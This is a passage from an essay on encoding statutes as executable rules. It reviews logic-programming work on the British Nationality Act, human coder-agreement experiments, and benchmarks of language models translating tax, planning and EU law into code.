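- **Parent rule:** full-time students with a dependent child do. This defeats the student rule.

| What the agency knows about the claimant | Rules that apply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not a student | Payment | Paid |
| Student without a child | Payment, student | Not paid |
| Student with a child | Payment, student, parent | Paid |
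| No record of whether she is studying | Payment | Paid |
| Student, with no record of whether she has a child | Payment, student | Not paid |

The last two rows follow from how the rules are layered. A missing record about the claimant's studies helps her, and a missing record about her child hurts her, although neither provision mentions records. Section 11 of the Nationality Act is layered the same way. It grants citizenship to a large group when the Act comes into force, withholds it from some of them, and restores it to those who meet a further condition.

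Suppose a third provision denies the payment to anyone who has moved abroad, and a student with a child moves to France. The parent rule supports paying her, but the new rule supports refusing. If the encoder has not ranked these two rules, defeasible logic draws no conclusion about the payment, which at least alerts the encoder to the conflict.

In this case she caused it herself. "Unless she has a dependent child" most naturally only lifts the ban on students who have a child. She wrote a rule that also grants them the money, so she took "unless" to state both when students are barred and when they are paid.

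Under lawyers' traditional guides for ranking rules, a later rule usually prevails over an earlier one, a specific rule over a general one, and a higher authority over a lower one. But an old, specific rule can conflict with a new, general one, and then somebody has to choose which prevails. Better notation, such as the syntax for exceptions in the Catala language, makes the encoder's ranking easier to see, but it does not show that the ranking is correct.

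### Duties that people break

Much of the Nationality Act defines who has which status, so the program mostly did not need a notion of duty. Many other laws set out what people must, may or must not do. Deontic logic adds symbols for obligation, permission and prohibition. In its simplest form, an act is forbidden if there is an obligation not to do it, and permitted if it is not forbidden.

Symbols for obligation are necessary because people break rules. If an encoder writes "the agency must pay by Friday" as "the agency pays by Friday", a payment the following Monday contradicts the program instead of counting as a breach.

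Duties that arise from a breach are harder to encode. Suppose the agency must pay by Friday, must add interest if it pays late, and ought to ensure that payments made on time carry no interest. It pays on Monday. The simplest deontic logic derives a duty not to add interest, because the agency ought to have paid on time and on-time payments ought to carry none. It also derives a duty to add interest, because the payment was late. One remedy is to rank the possible outcomes and choose the best one still available, which after Friday is a late payment with interest.

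*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) describes the handling of obligation, permission and prohibition as "far more complex than one would initially think". It works through one such problem from the EU's data protection regulation. Its framework, LogiKEy, lets a user run the same example under different deontic logics. An encoder therefore has to choose a logic as well as an interpretation of the statute, and the choice of logic can change which duties the program derives.

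Some provisions did not fit into if-then rules. Kowalski cites two from section 44 of the Nationality Act. One allows the Secretary of State to make discretionary decisions without giving reasons, and the other preserves the courts' power to hear cases about rights under the Act. Both matter to someone whose application has failed, but a program that only works out who is a citizen would leave them out.

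### Leith's objection

The sharpest attack on the project came from Philip Leith, who had written his doctorate in a computer science department and then moved to a law school. In *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming* (1986), he accused the Imperial team of having a "muddled view of the legal process".

Leith restated his case years later in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* (2010). He argued that the programmers mistook a statute's text for a set of settled rules, when lawyers work out what it means by arguing against each other. He invited readers to imagine two people in court, each waving a printout that declared them the winner. He and John Morison had interviewed barristers, who valued knowledge of procedure above knowledge of the substantive law. One barrister said of licensing law that the courts had defined every word of the statute, and that clients would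 pay to argue any tiny point. Leith blamed Hart's influence for the warm welcome law schools gave the programmers.

Sergot and colleagues had anticipated some of this criticism, stressing that they were trying only to apply rules mechanically to individual cases, not to simulate legal reasoning. Kowalski replied to the critics in the *Guardian* in April 1987, and according to Leith, Sergot later rejected nearly all of his points. In *How to become a British Citizen*, Kowalski (2011) still maintained that the Act's English resembles the conditional style of logic.

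The barristers' evidence has the same weakness as law reports, since clear cases such as Peter's citizenship don't need a barrister. Leith also complained that the team treated counterfactuals as simple if-then statements, but in their paper they called counterfactuals "notoriously difficult" and described their own treatment of them as unsatisfactory.

His criticism of the team's broader claims was stronger. He quotes Sergot writing in 1982 that a statute expressed in logic could "function as a program which interprets the law". But Sadri interpreted the Act, and the nationality program only applied her interpretation. Once courts began to decide cases under the Act, someone would have had to read their judgments and revise the rules.

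### Programs that recognise a doubtful term

Sergot was also working on the problem that Leith accused the programmers of ignoring. In *Open Texture and Argumentation*, Bench-Capon looks back on a 1980s paper in which he and Sergot proposed handling open-textured terms through argument. For Hart's park, such a program might produce one argument that an electric toy car is a vehicle, because it carries a person and propels itself, and another that it isn't, because it is a toy. The user would then need to know which argument was more persuasive. Bench-Capon and Sergot raised that question, and researchers were still working on it 25 years later.

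Gardner (1983), in *The Design of a Legal Analysis Program*, tried to make a program recognise when a question was doubtful. Her program analysed law examination problems about whether two parties had made a contract. It combined rules with stored examples of typical situations, not actual precedents, and could turn to the examples when the rules ran out or their answer needed checking. Her dissertation, *Artificial intelligence approach to legal reasoning*, required a legal program to distinguish the questions it can answer from those that lawyers "could seriously argue either way". The program did this adequately for a narrow class of problems.

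Gardner's approach clearly improves on the three-feature test for vehicles, which gave a definite answer in every case. But a program can only compare a new case with examples that somebody has already stored. *Formalizing multiple interpretation of legal knowledge* similarly argues that full automation would restrict programs that generate arguments to interpretations the programmer had anticipated, so a person has to be able to supply new ones.

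If encoding cannot remove open texture, it would help to know beforehand how much a law contains. In *The challenge of open-texture in law*, Guitton, Tamo-Larrieux and colleagues propose a way to measure it, so that an agency could judge whether a regulation is suitable for encoding. They treat a law's wording as one of three kinds of influence on how open a term is.

### Proof from the encoder's rules

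The team demonstrated the program in January 1984 to Home Office officials who had helped to draft the Act. The officials said a version like this could help with drafting. They had good reason to think so, since the encoding had shown that the Act did not settle when a foundling becomes a citizen or what happens if the parents turn up later. The exercise also showed that a student could capture the structure of a long statute in two months, including its cross-references and exceptions.

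It is harder to establish whether Sadri's rules capture the British Nationality Act correctly. Sergot and colleagues compared the rules to the axioms of a mathematical theory. Mathematicians can rigorously prove theorems from axioms, but they cannot justify the axioms themselves as rigorously. The team arrived at its rules by trial and error. When the program concludes that Peter is a citizen, it has proved only that his citizenship follows from those rules.

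Running the program can expose some bad readings, such as the one that denied citizenship to foundlings, but it does not help choose between readings that both work. A version that made foundlings citizens from birth would have run just as well as the version that made them citizens from discovery. Sergot and colleagues reported only one encoding of the Act, so their experiment could not show how often a second encoder would have read it differently.

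## Experiments in which people encode or apply the same rule

To learn how often encoders read the same statute differently, researchers have to give it to several of them and compare the results. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology*, a 2025 preprint, identifies only one earlier experiment of this kind, conducted in Australia in late 2020.

### Three coders and the Copyright Act

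In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) asked three research assistants with legal training to encode parts of Australia's Copyright Act 1968. The three had already worked together on a project to encode Commonwealth statutes. They used Turnip, a language that combines defeasible rules with symbols for obligation, permission and prohibition. Coders first define "atoms", statements that can be true or false, such as "the work is a computer program", and then join them into if-then rules.

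In the first week the coders worked alone for up to seven and a half hours each and could not talk to one another. They encoded four exceptions that let people use copyright material without permission for research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and news reporting. In the second week they encoded three other sections, which cover what copyright in a work consists of, which works have it and what infringes it. This time they spent two hours in an online meeting drafting a shared list of atoms before working alone again. In both weeks they encoded only the words of the Act, without the case law.

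A program then compared the coders' files in pairs. The score is the number of items two coders share, divided by the average number they wrote. If one coder writes 40 rules, another writes 60, and they have 10 in common, the score is 10/50, or 20 percent. At first, items counted as shared only if their wording matched exactly. The researchers then cleaned the files by hand and ran the comparison again. They made names consistent, removed words such as "the", put verbs in the present tense and repaired rules that would not run.

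| Average similarity between two coders | Week one, working alone | Week two, after agreeing on terms |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms, as written | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Atoms, after cleaning | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after cleaning | 16.85% | 38.72% |

In the first week, no two coders wrote an identical rule. In the second week, one pair scored 3.03 percent, roughly one shared rule, and the other two pairs scored zero, which gives the average of 1.01 percent. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) later reported that about 3 percent of the independently written rules matched in meaning. This seems to misread the 3.03 percent, which measures exact matches in the second week. Witt and colleagues did not score meaning, since their cleaning dealt mainly with syntax.

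The meeting seems to have given the coders a common vocabulary, but they still built different rules from it. Even after cleaning, the average score for rules in the second week was under 40 percent.

### Different wording and different law

Some of this disagreement is harmless, because a coder can write "if A or B, then C" as one rule or two and the program will reach the same conclusions. The score also falls when one coder divides the text more finely than another. In the second week, one coder wrote 24 rules and another wrote 43. Even if all 24 had appeared in the longer file, their score would have been only 72 percent.

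Other differences look harmless and aren't. Under section 31(1)(c), the owner of copyright in a literary work other than a computer program has the exclusive right to rent out sound recordings of it. Two coders handled the exception differently. In simplified form:

```
Coder A
    if the work is literary and is not a computer program,
        the owner has the rental right

Coder B
    if the work is literary, the owner has the rental right
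    if the work is a computer program, the owner does not
    the second rule outranks the first
```

Witt and colleagues consider both versions technically sound and find Coder A's more straightforward. The two give the same result if the user has said whether the work is a computer program, but different results if the user has not. In defeasible logic a rule applies only once all its conditions have been established, so without that information nobody can show under Coder A's version that the owner has the right, while under Coder B's version the owner has it until somebody shows that the work is a computer program. As with the foundlings in the British Nationality Act, the form of the rule determines who bears the burden of proof.

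Section 40(2) lists five matters to which "regard shall be had" in deciding whether someone has dealt fairly with a work for research or study. Two coders wrote these as obligations, while the third wrote them as plain statements, so the third coder's program cannot treat ignoring one of the matters as a breach. In the rules the paper prints for this section, only one coder included the substantiality of the part copied.

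Witt and colleagues' attempt to reconcile the encodings shows how easily a rule linking them can change the law. One coder had used a single atom for "research or study", while another had written eight, including "work produced by a person lecturing in the course of study". Witt and colleagues preferred the finer version, partly because a court had considered research and study separately. They suggested a linking rule under which any of the eight atoms would establish that the purpose was research or study. But the exception concerns why somebody is *using* a work, whereas the eight atoms concern why somebody *produced* it. Read literally, the linking rule would let a person who copied a lecturer's notes to sell them meet the purpose condition, although the dealing would still have to be fair. Witt and colleagues warn that restructuring a rule to suit the programming language can alter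 its meaning.

The coders often declined to interpret open-textured words, marking atoms such as "sufficient acknowledgment of the work" with an asterisk to show that a person would have to decide. These words therefore caused less trouble than one might expect, and much of the disagreement was about how the provisions fit together, which encoders usually regard as safe to encode.

Witt and colleagues recommend that coders first agree on key terms and divide the text into small units, or atoms, which they can combine later. The team should then follow a process they call legal alignment. It reads the provision, places it in the context of the whole Act, considers Parliament's purpose, turns to the traditional canons of construction if doubt remains, and returns to the words to write the code. Finally, it tests the code against cases with known answers. They also recommend that teams include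 people who know the area of law, people who know statutory interpretation and people who can program.

Under the Australian Constitution, courts decide actual disputes, so encoders cannot ask one in advance which reading of a provision is right. Horner and colleagues point out that this limits any attempt to create a gold standard, meaning a reference encoding against which to score the others. Only a court can supply an authoritative interpretation, and it does so only for the provisions that a case depends on.

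### Agreement under supervision

In the 2025 preprint, researchers tried to raise agreement by giving coders a stricter method. The coders named each atom using one of five patterns, such as subject-predicate-object, then identified the obligations and permissions, and only then wrote the rules. Eight law students in Dhaka worked in two groups of four, each producing one encoding. The researchers also manually matched atoms and rules that were worded differently but meant the same thing.

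When the research team trained and monitored the groups, the groups' rules were 86.7 percent similar as written and about 97 percent similar in meaning. When the groups worked independently, the figures fell to 18.05 and 37.5 percent. The preprint describes the results as encouraging, but the independent figures seem more informative. Two groups guided by the same supervisors may agree because they have learned the supervisors' reading, so their agreement does not show that the text has only one reading.

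The choice of sections also makes it impossible to tell from either experiment how much the help contributed. In both, the coders had help with sections 31, 32 and 36, which define copyright and infringement, but no help with the exceptions, which may be harder to encode. Witt and colleagues chose different sections for the two weeks so that the coders would not become too familiar with the text, and they acknowledge that this rules out a direct comparison. Researchers could solve the problem by giving half the coders help with the exceptions and the other half help with the definitions.

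Some of the disagreement in Dhaka also came from mistakes. The preprint reports that some students overlooked conditions or misunderstood the structure of a provision, and that none were native speakers of English. A low score therefore reflects both mistakes and reasonable differences of interpretation, so it does not prove that statutes are indeterminate.

### Programmers paired with law students

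Teams that combine legal and programming expertise are a popular remedy, and *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) tested them. Fifteen teams received an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code that contained both definite and open-ended provisions. Each team had to build a tool that would ask members of the public about their circumstances and tell them how the law applied. Five teams consisted of a single computer scientist, four were pairs of computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. The researchers collected more than 100 hours of screen recordings, along with conversations, messages and successive versions of the code.

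Most of the tools gave incorrect legal advice, and they tended to present the law as stricter than it is. This was true even of teams with a law student. The participants did not recognise the errors, and the computer scientists in particular were more confident in their tools than the results justified.

Escher and colleagues attribute the problem to training. They say computer scientists learn to reason within a fixed set of rules and ignore whatever lies outside it, whereas lawyers learn to weigh economic, moral and political considerations too. One of their examples is a contract clause that forbids an employee to work for a competitor. Someone who follows the plain words would always enforce it, but a lawyer who considers competition and workers' welfare might release the employee in some circumstances. The teams had no good way to reconcile these approaches, so the law student's knowledge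 was often left out of the program.

The study covered student teams working on one statute in short sessions, and its analysis was qualitative, so it doesn't show how often professional teams make such errors. It also had no teams made up only of law students. Some of the mistakes may have come from how the students read the bankruptcy excerpt, and a bankruptcy lawyer might have done better. Escher and colleagues reply that real legal software is often built under similar conditions, with short deadlines and developers trained in law or programming but not both.

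Their results also show a weakness in the copyright experiments, which measured only whether coders agreed with one another. Teams that all encoded a bankruptcy provision too strictly in the same way would still score well on agreement. Overly strict tools are especially likely to go uncorrected, because people who are wrongly told that the law doesn't help them may never file a claim.

### Readers who weigh text against purpose

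People can agree on what a rule's words mean and still disagree about whether someone broke it. Hart and Fuller argued about this using invented cases. In *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020) gave volunteers similar cases.

The first study had 272 participants, recruited through social media. Their average age was under 25, and 227 reported no legal training. They read about a restaurant owner who banned dogs to spare customers the nuisance after one had run around, jumped and barked. Each participant then judged four incidents from a set of eight. In one, a customer carried a dog in her purse that was so quiet and still that people could mistake it for a teddy bear. In others, the customer brought a taxidermied dog or a dog in a very realistic pig costume. Participants said whether the customer had broken the rule, then rated from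 1 to 7 how clearly the thing was a dog, looked like one, behaved like one and bothered other customers.

Three further experiments varied the facts and the conditions. Across all four studies, both a rule's text and its purpose affected people's judgments, but the text had more influence. That balance shifted with the conditions. Participants were more likely to consider whether the person deserved blame when the conditions encouraged a spontaneous judgment, and conditions that encouraged analysis removed that effect.

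These results give some support to encoding the words of a rule, since a program that tested only whether the animal was a dog would probably match more readers than one that tested only whether it annoyed anybody. But Fuller was right that many people consider purpose, and the shift between conditions suggests that "the ordinary reading" depends partly on how long someone thinks. A program that applies one fixed test will disagree with some readers, however well its author chose the test.

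The purpose was easy to identify in the restaurant scenario because the researchers stated it in a sentence. Statutes often have several purposes, and legislators may have disagreed about them. At most 45 participants in the first study had legal training, a small sample for learning how lawyers differ from other people. Lay opinion also cannot settle what a technical term means in law.

*Comparative judgement for experimental philosophy* also uses the rule banning vehicles from the park. It shows people pairs of possible vehicles and asks some of them which is the better example of a vehicle, and others which would be the worse violation of the rule. An encoder who defines "vehicle" and then bans whatever meets the definition assumes that the two questions have the same answer.

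### Comparing answers instead of wording

The copyright experiments compared the wording or the meaning of individual rules, but a claimant cares about the result. Suppose a benefit rule excludes people whose savings exceed $10,000, and three encoders write:

- **Encoding A:** refuse if savings are above $10,000, otherwise pay.
- **Encoding B:** pay if savings are $10,000 or less, otherwise refuse.
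- **Encoding C:** refuse if savings are $10,000 or more, otherwise pay.

| Claimant's savings | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9,999 | Paid | Paid | Paid |
| $10,000 | Paid | Paid | Refused |
| $10,001 | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Not recorded | Paid | Refused | Paid |

The last row assumes that a comparison with a missing figure always fails. In code, A and C differ by one character, so a program that compares text would rate them almost identical, but they give different results for anyone with exactly $10,000. A and B look quite different but give the same result for everyone whose savings are on record. If few claimants have exactly $10,000 and many have no recorded figure, the choice between A and B will affect far more people than the choice between A and C.

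To tell whether two encodings differ in law or only in wording, researchers could measure the proportion of cases in which they give different results. They would run every encoding on the same cases, some from an agency's ordinary files and some written to test boundaries and missing data. They should report the two sets separately, because only the ordinary files show how many claimants a difference affects.

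Researchers would have to describe the test cases in ordinary facts. If they entered the purpose as "research or study" in each copyright program, they would have made the hardest decision themselves. They could instead ask several people to read a description of what somebody copied and why, and to choose the inputs for each program. Running all the programs on one agreed set of inputs would then show whether a different outcome came from the code or from the person who classified the facts.

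Identical results would still not prove the encodings right, as the bankruptcy tools show. The acceptance tests that Witt and colleagues propose would help, because they check a program against cases whose answers come from the statute or the courts. The copyright team ran only preliminary tests of this kind, using selected case law, and left a full set for later research. Such tests would also be biased towards unusual disputes, because law reports are.

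Neither copyright experiment asked a coder to encode the same section twice, so nobody knows how much of the variation between coders would also appear between one coder's attempts a month apart. A baseline for officials is also missing. To test the argument that an encoding only has to do as well as the officials it replaces, researchers would need to give the same claims to several officials, each deciding alone. If the officials disagreed about five claims in a hundred and the programs about two, the programs would be more consistent.

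## Tests of language models that turn statutes into code

Repeating an encoding experiment with people is slow. Horner and colleagues cite anecdotal reports from large projects that experienced coders manage four or five pages a day and risk burning out. A language model can draft the same rules in far less time, and since 2025 several teams have measured how good the drafts are.

### From provision to program

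Horner and colleagues worked with Australia's Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code, which includes rules on how phone companies handle complaints. A model first split the text into short snippets. One snippet allows a company to close a complaint only with the customer's consent, or after it has complied with certain other clauses. The researchers gave each snippet to the model they were testing, with step-by-step instructions and three worked examples, and asked for rules in defeasible deontic logic. Leaving out the other clauses, a good answer looks like this:

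```
Rule 1: if there is a complaint, the company must not close it
Rule 2: if there is a complaint and the customer consents,
        the company may close it
        (Rule 2 outranks Rule 1)
```

Researchers next run the rules on the facts of a case. If a company closes a complaint without the customer's agreement, for example, the program should report a breach. The researchers then score the result against an expert's encoding or a list of correct answers.

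Horner and colleagues compared models' rules, rather than their results, with an encoding written by experts. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, wrote 57 rules for the subsections in the test, and 36 of them matched one of the experts' 52 rules. Its precision, the share of its rules that matched, was 63 percent (36/57), and its recall, the share of the experts' rules that it found, was 69 percent (36/52). The older GPT-4o (May 2024), after extra training on other parts of the code, also matched 36 rules but wrote only 45, so its precision was 80 percent.

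### Results on tax law, planning law and tax forms

Other teams run the code and check the answers. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* used nine sections of the US federal tax code, which researchers had edited to be self-contained and unambiguous. It tested models on 100 invented taxpayers whose correct tax was known. A model had to write a Prolog program containing the relevant rules and the taxpayer's facts. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the true figure to the nearest dollar. If the program crashed or ran for more than ten seconds, the case counted as unanswered.

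In a second version of the test, the model received an expert's encoding of the statutes, plus five similar cases already translated into Prolog. It had to encode only the new taxpayer's facts.

| Model and release date | Writes rules and facts (right / wrong / unanswered) | Writes facts only (right / wrong / unanswered) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 39 / 31 / 30 | 87 / 8 / 5 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 75 / 15 / 10 | 81 / 13 / 6 |
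| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 53 / 13 / 34 | 86 / 9 / 5 |

GPT-4.1 got more than twice as many cases right once it no longer had to encode the statute, though the solved examples must account for some of the improvement. GPT-5, the newest of the three models, did worse than o3 at writing its own rules, mainly because more of its programs produced no answer. When GPT-5 calculated the tax directly, without writing a program, it got 76 cases right and 24 wrong.

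In *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, Graus (2026) tested GPT-5.1 (November 2025) on the Dutch Environment and Planning Act. The Act has an online government portal where people check whether they need a permit for, say, a wind turbine. The portal uses decision models, which are chains of small tables that turn a user's answers into an outcome. Graus asked GPT-5.1 to rebuild 95 of these models from the legal text. He could run 58 of the rebuilt models on every combination of answers, 13,080 in all. On average, they gave the same outcome as the government's models in 51 to 53 percent of combinations.

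That average is a harsh measure because it gives combinations that almost never occur the same weight as common ones. The results also varied widely. Graus made five attempts at each decision model, changing only the worked example in the prompt. For 19 of the 58 decision models, the best attempt agreed with the government's version on every combination. The quality of the encoding therefore depended partly on which example the prompt included.

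Singhal and Breaux (2025), in *Legal Requirements Translation from Law*, report a much higher figure for a different task. They translated the data breach laws of 13 American states into Python, and the code passed 89.4 percent of their tests. But the tests checked whether the code had recorded the parts of each provision, such as its conditions, its exceptions and whether it imposes a duty. Maryland requires a delayed notice to go out "as soon as reasonably practicable", and their sample encoding stores those words as text without working out whether a particular company is late.

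The best results come from the newest models. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had models translate US tax forms and their official instructions into code, with one small function for each box on a form. They tested the programs on sample returns that accountants had prepared. In a single pass, GPT-6 (September 2026) got every return right for the 2024 tax year and 95 percent for 2025. Claude Opus 5.5, from the same month, got 92 percent right for 2024 and 52.5 percent for 2025.

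GPT-6 did far worse when it filled in the 2025 returns without writing code first. It got 38 percent right, or 66 percent with web search. Judging by the percentages, the team scored the two methods on different numbers of returns, so the gap between them is approximate.

Han and colleagues then added a repair loop, which ran each program on a separate set of sample returns, found the boxes with wrong values and prompted the model to rewrite only the functions that produced them. For 2025, this raised GPT-6's score to 100 percent and the older GPT-5.5's from 17.5 to 95 percent. For 2024, GPT-5.5 stayed at 35 percent, mainly because it kept miscalculating the refund line, which made every return with a refund wrong.

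A program can score perfectly on sample returns and still contain errors. The 51 returns for 2024 reached nearly every box but only 73 percent of the program's branches, the alternative paths that code takes depending on whether a condition holds. The untested branches could contain mistakes that affect only unusual taxpayers.

### Crashes, misreadings and silent choices

Some errors in an encoding are much easier to notice than others. The most obvious failure is code that will not run. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites a test by Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger in which 88.8 percent of the code that GPT-4.1 wrote for French tax law was valid Catala. *Time as Structure* (2026) used Catala to recompute dates from legal documents, and 40 of 45 programs ran. A computer detects these failures automatically, so an agency can send those cases to a person.

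A misreading is worse because the code runs but contradicts a provision whose meaning is clear. In the Australian test, one set of rules allowed the company to close a complaint if the customer consented but left out the ban on closing it otherwise, so closing a complaint without consent would not have been a breach. Output from an early prompt turned the permission into a duty, so the company had to close the complaint as soon as the customer consented.

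A misreading can also go unnoticed when a generated decision model looks like the official one. Graus measured how closely the layout of each generated model resembled the government's. The model for wind turbine noise scored 0.85 out of 1 but gave the right outcome in only 30 percent of combinations. The model for alarm installations was right every time but scored only 0.37, because the government's version contained steps that made no difference to the result.

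Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, found misreadings without using a gold standard. They asked nine models available in spring 2026 to encode ten provisions of EU law, then compared the encodings with one another. A language model matched the conditions that two encodings shared. A SAT solver, a program that searches for inputs that make a logical formula true, then looked for every combination of conditions for which one encoding returned yes and the other no.

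For example, EU consumer law protects people against unfair contract terms that they did not individually negotiate. Kimi K2.5 treated a term as not negotiated only if the supplier had drafted it in advance and could not prove any negotiation. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1 treated either condition as sufficient. The encodings therefore disagree when exactly one condition holds, and the solver finds both such cases.

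Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote a story based on one of the disagreements for a lawyer to judge. A gym manager improvises a clause that caps the gym's liability for injuries at €500, and he cannot show that the customer, Maria, had negotiated it. Under Kimi K2.5's encoding, the clause is fair and binds Maria. Vernie and Grabmair say this is wrong, because the rule about proof exists to help the consumer and adds no further requirement.

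The remaining kind of error occurs when a model chooses, without flagging it, between two readings that lawyers could defend. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans systems that use biometric data to sort people by race. It exempts labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, and "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". The wording leaves unclear whether police systems must also use lawfully acquired data.

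Vernie and Grabmair's method produced a case about a company that sells police forces a system for inferring race from faces. Four of the nine encodings exempted any use in law enforcement, four required the data to be lawfully acquired and so banned the system, and one did not settle the point. Human readers also disagree about this exception. The European Commission's guidelines treat law enforcement as one example within a single exception, while civil-society groups argue that the wording supports a narrower reading.

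All eight encodings reached their answers without crashing or contradicting the text. A police force that received only one of them could not have told that half the others gave the opposite answer.

### When the gold standard is one of the readings

Suppose that an official writes the gold standard for Article 5 and has to decide whether the police system is legal. She must put one answer in the key. The scores then depend on her reading:

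| Encodings | If her key exempts all law enforcement | If her key also requires lawfully acquired data |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1, Qwen 3.5 | Right | Wrong |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.7, Mistral L3 | Wrong | Right |

Whichever answer key the scorer writes, four models receive full marks for a choice they did not disclose. The other four lose marks for a reading that a lawyer could defend, and the score makes them look as careless as a model that misread the gym clause. Neither key scores whether a model disclosed its choice, because the scorer has already chosen one reading. A model that stopped and asked a lawyer what the exception meant would score nothing under either key, although that might be the most useful response.

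In the Australian test, the experts' reference encoding omits part of one clause. The clause requires the company to explain how it prioritises and escalates complaints if a customer is unhappy with the timeframes or asks for urgent treatment, but the encoding covers only unhappy customers. Some models also wrote rules for customers who ask for urgent treatment, which lowered their precision. A model that made the same omission as the experts would not have been penalised for it. Horner and colleagues acknowledge that the measure cannot distinguish a justified addition from an invented one.

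Even the rules in that reference were hard to count. The team that first used it reported 36 rules for these subsections, while Horner and colleagues counted 52. If the total were 36, o3's 36 matches would have meant perfect recall.

Human-written references contain plain mistakes too. Han and colleagues picked 50 boxes at random and compared Claude Opus 5.5's code with the human-written version. Seven differed, six of them because of the model's mistakes. In the seventh, the human-written code mistakenly gave widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit instead of the $200,000 in the official instructions.

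Some researchers avoid this problem by choosing material that leaves little to interpret. Editing had removed all ambiguity from the tax statutes in the Prolog test. Graus gave GPT-5.1 the questions to ask the user and, for outcome tests, the possible results, so the government's lawyers had already decided which facts mattered. Without the list of questions, the model made up about one and a half times as many as the government asks. Han and colleagues chose tax forms partly because they "require substantially less legal interpretation" than statutes and regulations.

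GPT-6's near-perfect score is strong evidence that it can turn clear official instructions into code, which is a large part of what benefit and tax agencies need. But staff at the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, had already decided what the statute meant when they wrote those instructions. Han and colleagues did not ask GPT-6 to work from the statute itself, so it is hard to say how good the newest models are at interpreting a statute.

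Researchers can reduce the gold-standard problem but not fully solve it. They could ask several lawyers to write the answer key independently, mark the provisions where the lawyers disagree, and report those provisions separately. A model would then earn credit for saying that those provisions are doubtful. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* describes other studies that take their answers from outside sources, such as court judgments or commercial tax software.

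### What a human reviewer misses

Graus concludes that a person must still check the output before it carries legal authority, but he did not test how well people do this. The most direct evidence comes from Wiles's own mistakes, which he reports in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Wiles asked the January 2024 version of ChatGPT-4 to translate four English rules into code. He ran the code, read the results and told the model when it was wrong, but he still accepted three faulty translations and noticed the faults only when he was preparing the paper.

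- **The dress code.** People who are not wearing a tie, or who are blond, must leave the room. The code ordered everybody out. Three of the four people in the test really did have to leave, so the results looked healthy, but the fourth was Alice, who had a tie and wasn't blond.
- **The secretary.** If a manager has a duty to do something, his secretary must write it in his agenda. The code never checked whether the man was a manager. The model had even written the correct expected answer beside one test, and the program printed the opposite directly below it.
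- **The satellite.** A satellite must stay more than 200 kilometres from the International Space Station. The code measured distance along the ground, so a satellite 400 kilometres directly above the station would have counted as zero kilometres away.

Wiles had a motive to look carefully, and the errors were visible in a few lines of output. A civil servant checking hundreds of rules written by somebody else's software has a harder job. The law students and programmers in Escher and colleagues' study did not recognise the errors in their own bankruptcy tools, which suggests the problem isn't confined to code written by models.

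His account is one person's experience with four sentences and a model that is now more than two years old. Newer models would probably get all four right, but that wouldn't show that reviewers catch the errors that remain. A better test would be to plant known misreadings and silent choices in a set of encodings, give the encodings to lawyers and programmers, and count how many of the planted problems each group finds.

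Reviewers may do better if they judge concrete cases instead of reading code. To check the 50 boxes, Han and colleagues had an AI coding tool either prove that the two versions always gave the same answer or find an input on which they differed. It proved the versions equivalent for 43 boxes. People then had to review only the other seven, each with an example that exposed the difference, and they could tell which version was wrong.

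Vernie and Grabmair apply the same idea to legal language with their stories, since any consumer lawyer can say whether Maria should win. But they did not measure how accurately lawyers judge such stories, or check that the stories faithfully describe the underlying disagreement.

A story also tests only one outcome. GLM-5.1 gave the right answer in Maria's case but, like Kimi K2.5, it required a term to have been drafted in advance to count as not negotiated. Under the directive, that is only one way for a term to qualify. Comparing the two encodings could not reveal the mistake because both contained it, and a lawyer who checked only GLM-5.1's answer would have missed it too.

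### Many readings, or one more interpreter

Models make it practical to encode the same provision several times, which is the best argument for using them. Sergot and colleagues studied a single encoding, whereas Vernie and Grabmair had nine of each provision. Even among the pairs of encodings with the most similar structure, 58 percent gave different answers on at least one combination of facts. Vernie and Grabmair suggest using the same method on encodings that people wrote, or on a statute before and after an amendment. A drafter who saw the disagreement over Article 5 in time could have added a few words to the exception.

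Models can disagree for several reasons. Vernie and Grabmair gave each model only the text of the article, without the definitions elsewhere in the law, official guidance or court decisions that a lawyer would consult. Looking these up would quickly resolve some of the disagreements. The number of differing cases per pair also varied by a factor of a thousand or more, so someone has to choose which ones a lawyer will see. Vernie and Grabmair used their own selection rules to reduce the whole collection to 148 cases.

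Agreement between two encodings of a statute is limited evidence that they are correct. In the Prolog tests, o3 working alone answered 90 cases and got 15 wrong, or about one in six. When the researchers accepted only answers that two separate programs by o3 agreed on, it answered 74 and got 9 wrong, or about one in eight. In those 9 cases, both programs gave the same wrong answer. *Time as Structure* explains, in a warning about dates, that two encodings will agree and both be wrong if they share the same misreading.

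The argument against using models is that they add an interpreter nobody appointed. Someone can at least ask a clerk or a contractor why she chose a reading. A model's reading of Article 5 comes with no record that a choice was made, and the official who signs off the code may not know that he has approved one. Human programmers also leave such choices unrecorded, but a model's reading of a clause could spread further because many agencies might use the same model.

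Which argument is stronger depends on how an agency uses the output. If it asks one model for one program, it gets code that interprets the statute without authority, and no warning that this has happened. If it asks several models and sends the cases on which they differ to a lawyer with authority to decide, it can find possible ambiguities that would previously have been too expensive to look for. Someone still needs to check the provisions on which all the models agree.

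A majority vote among the models would not establish which reading is the law. On the police system, the vote would have been tied four to four, and one more model could have broken the tie without settling the legal question.

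## Government trials of Rules as Code

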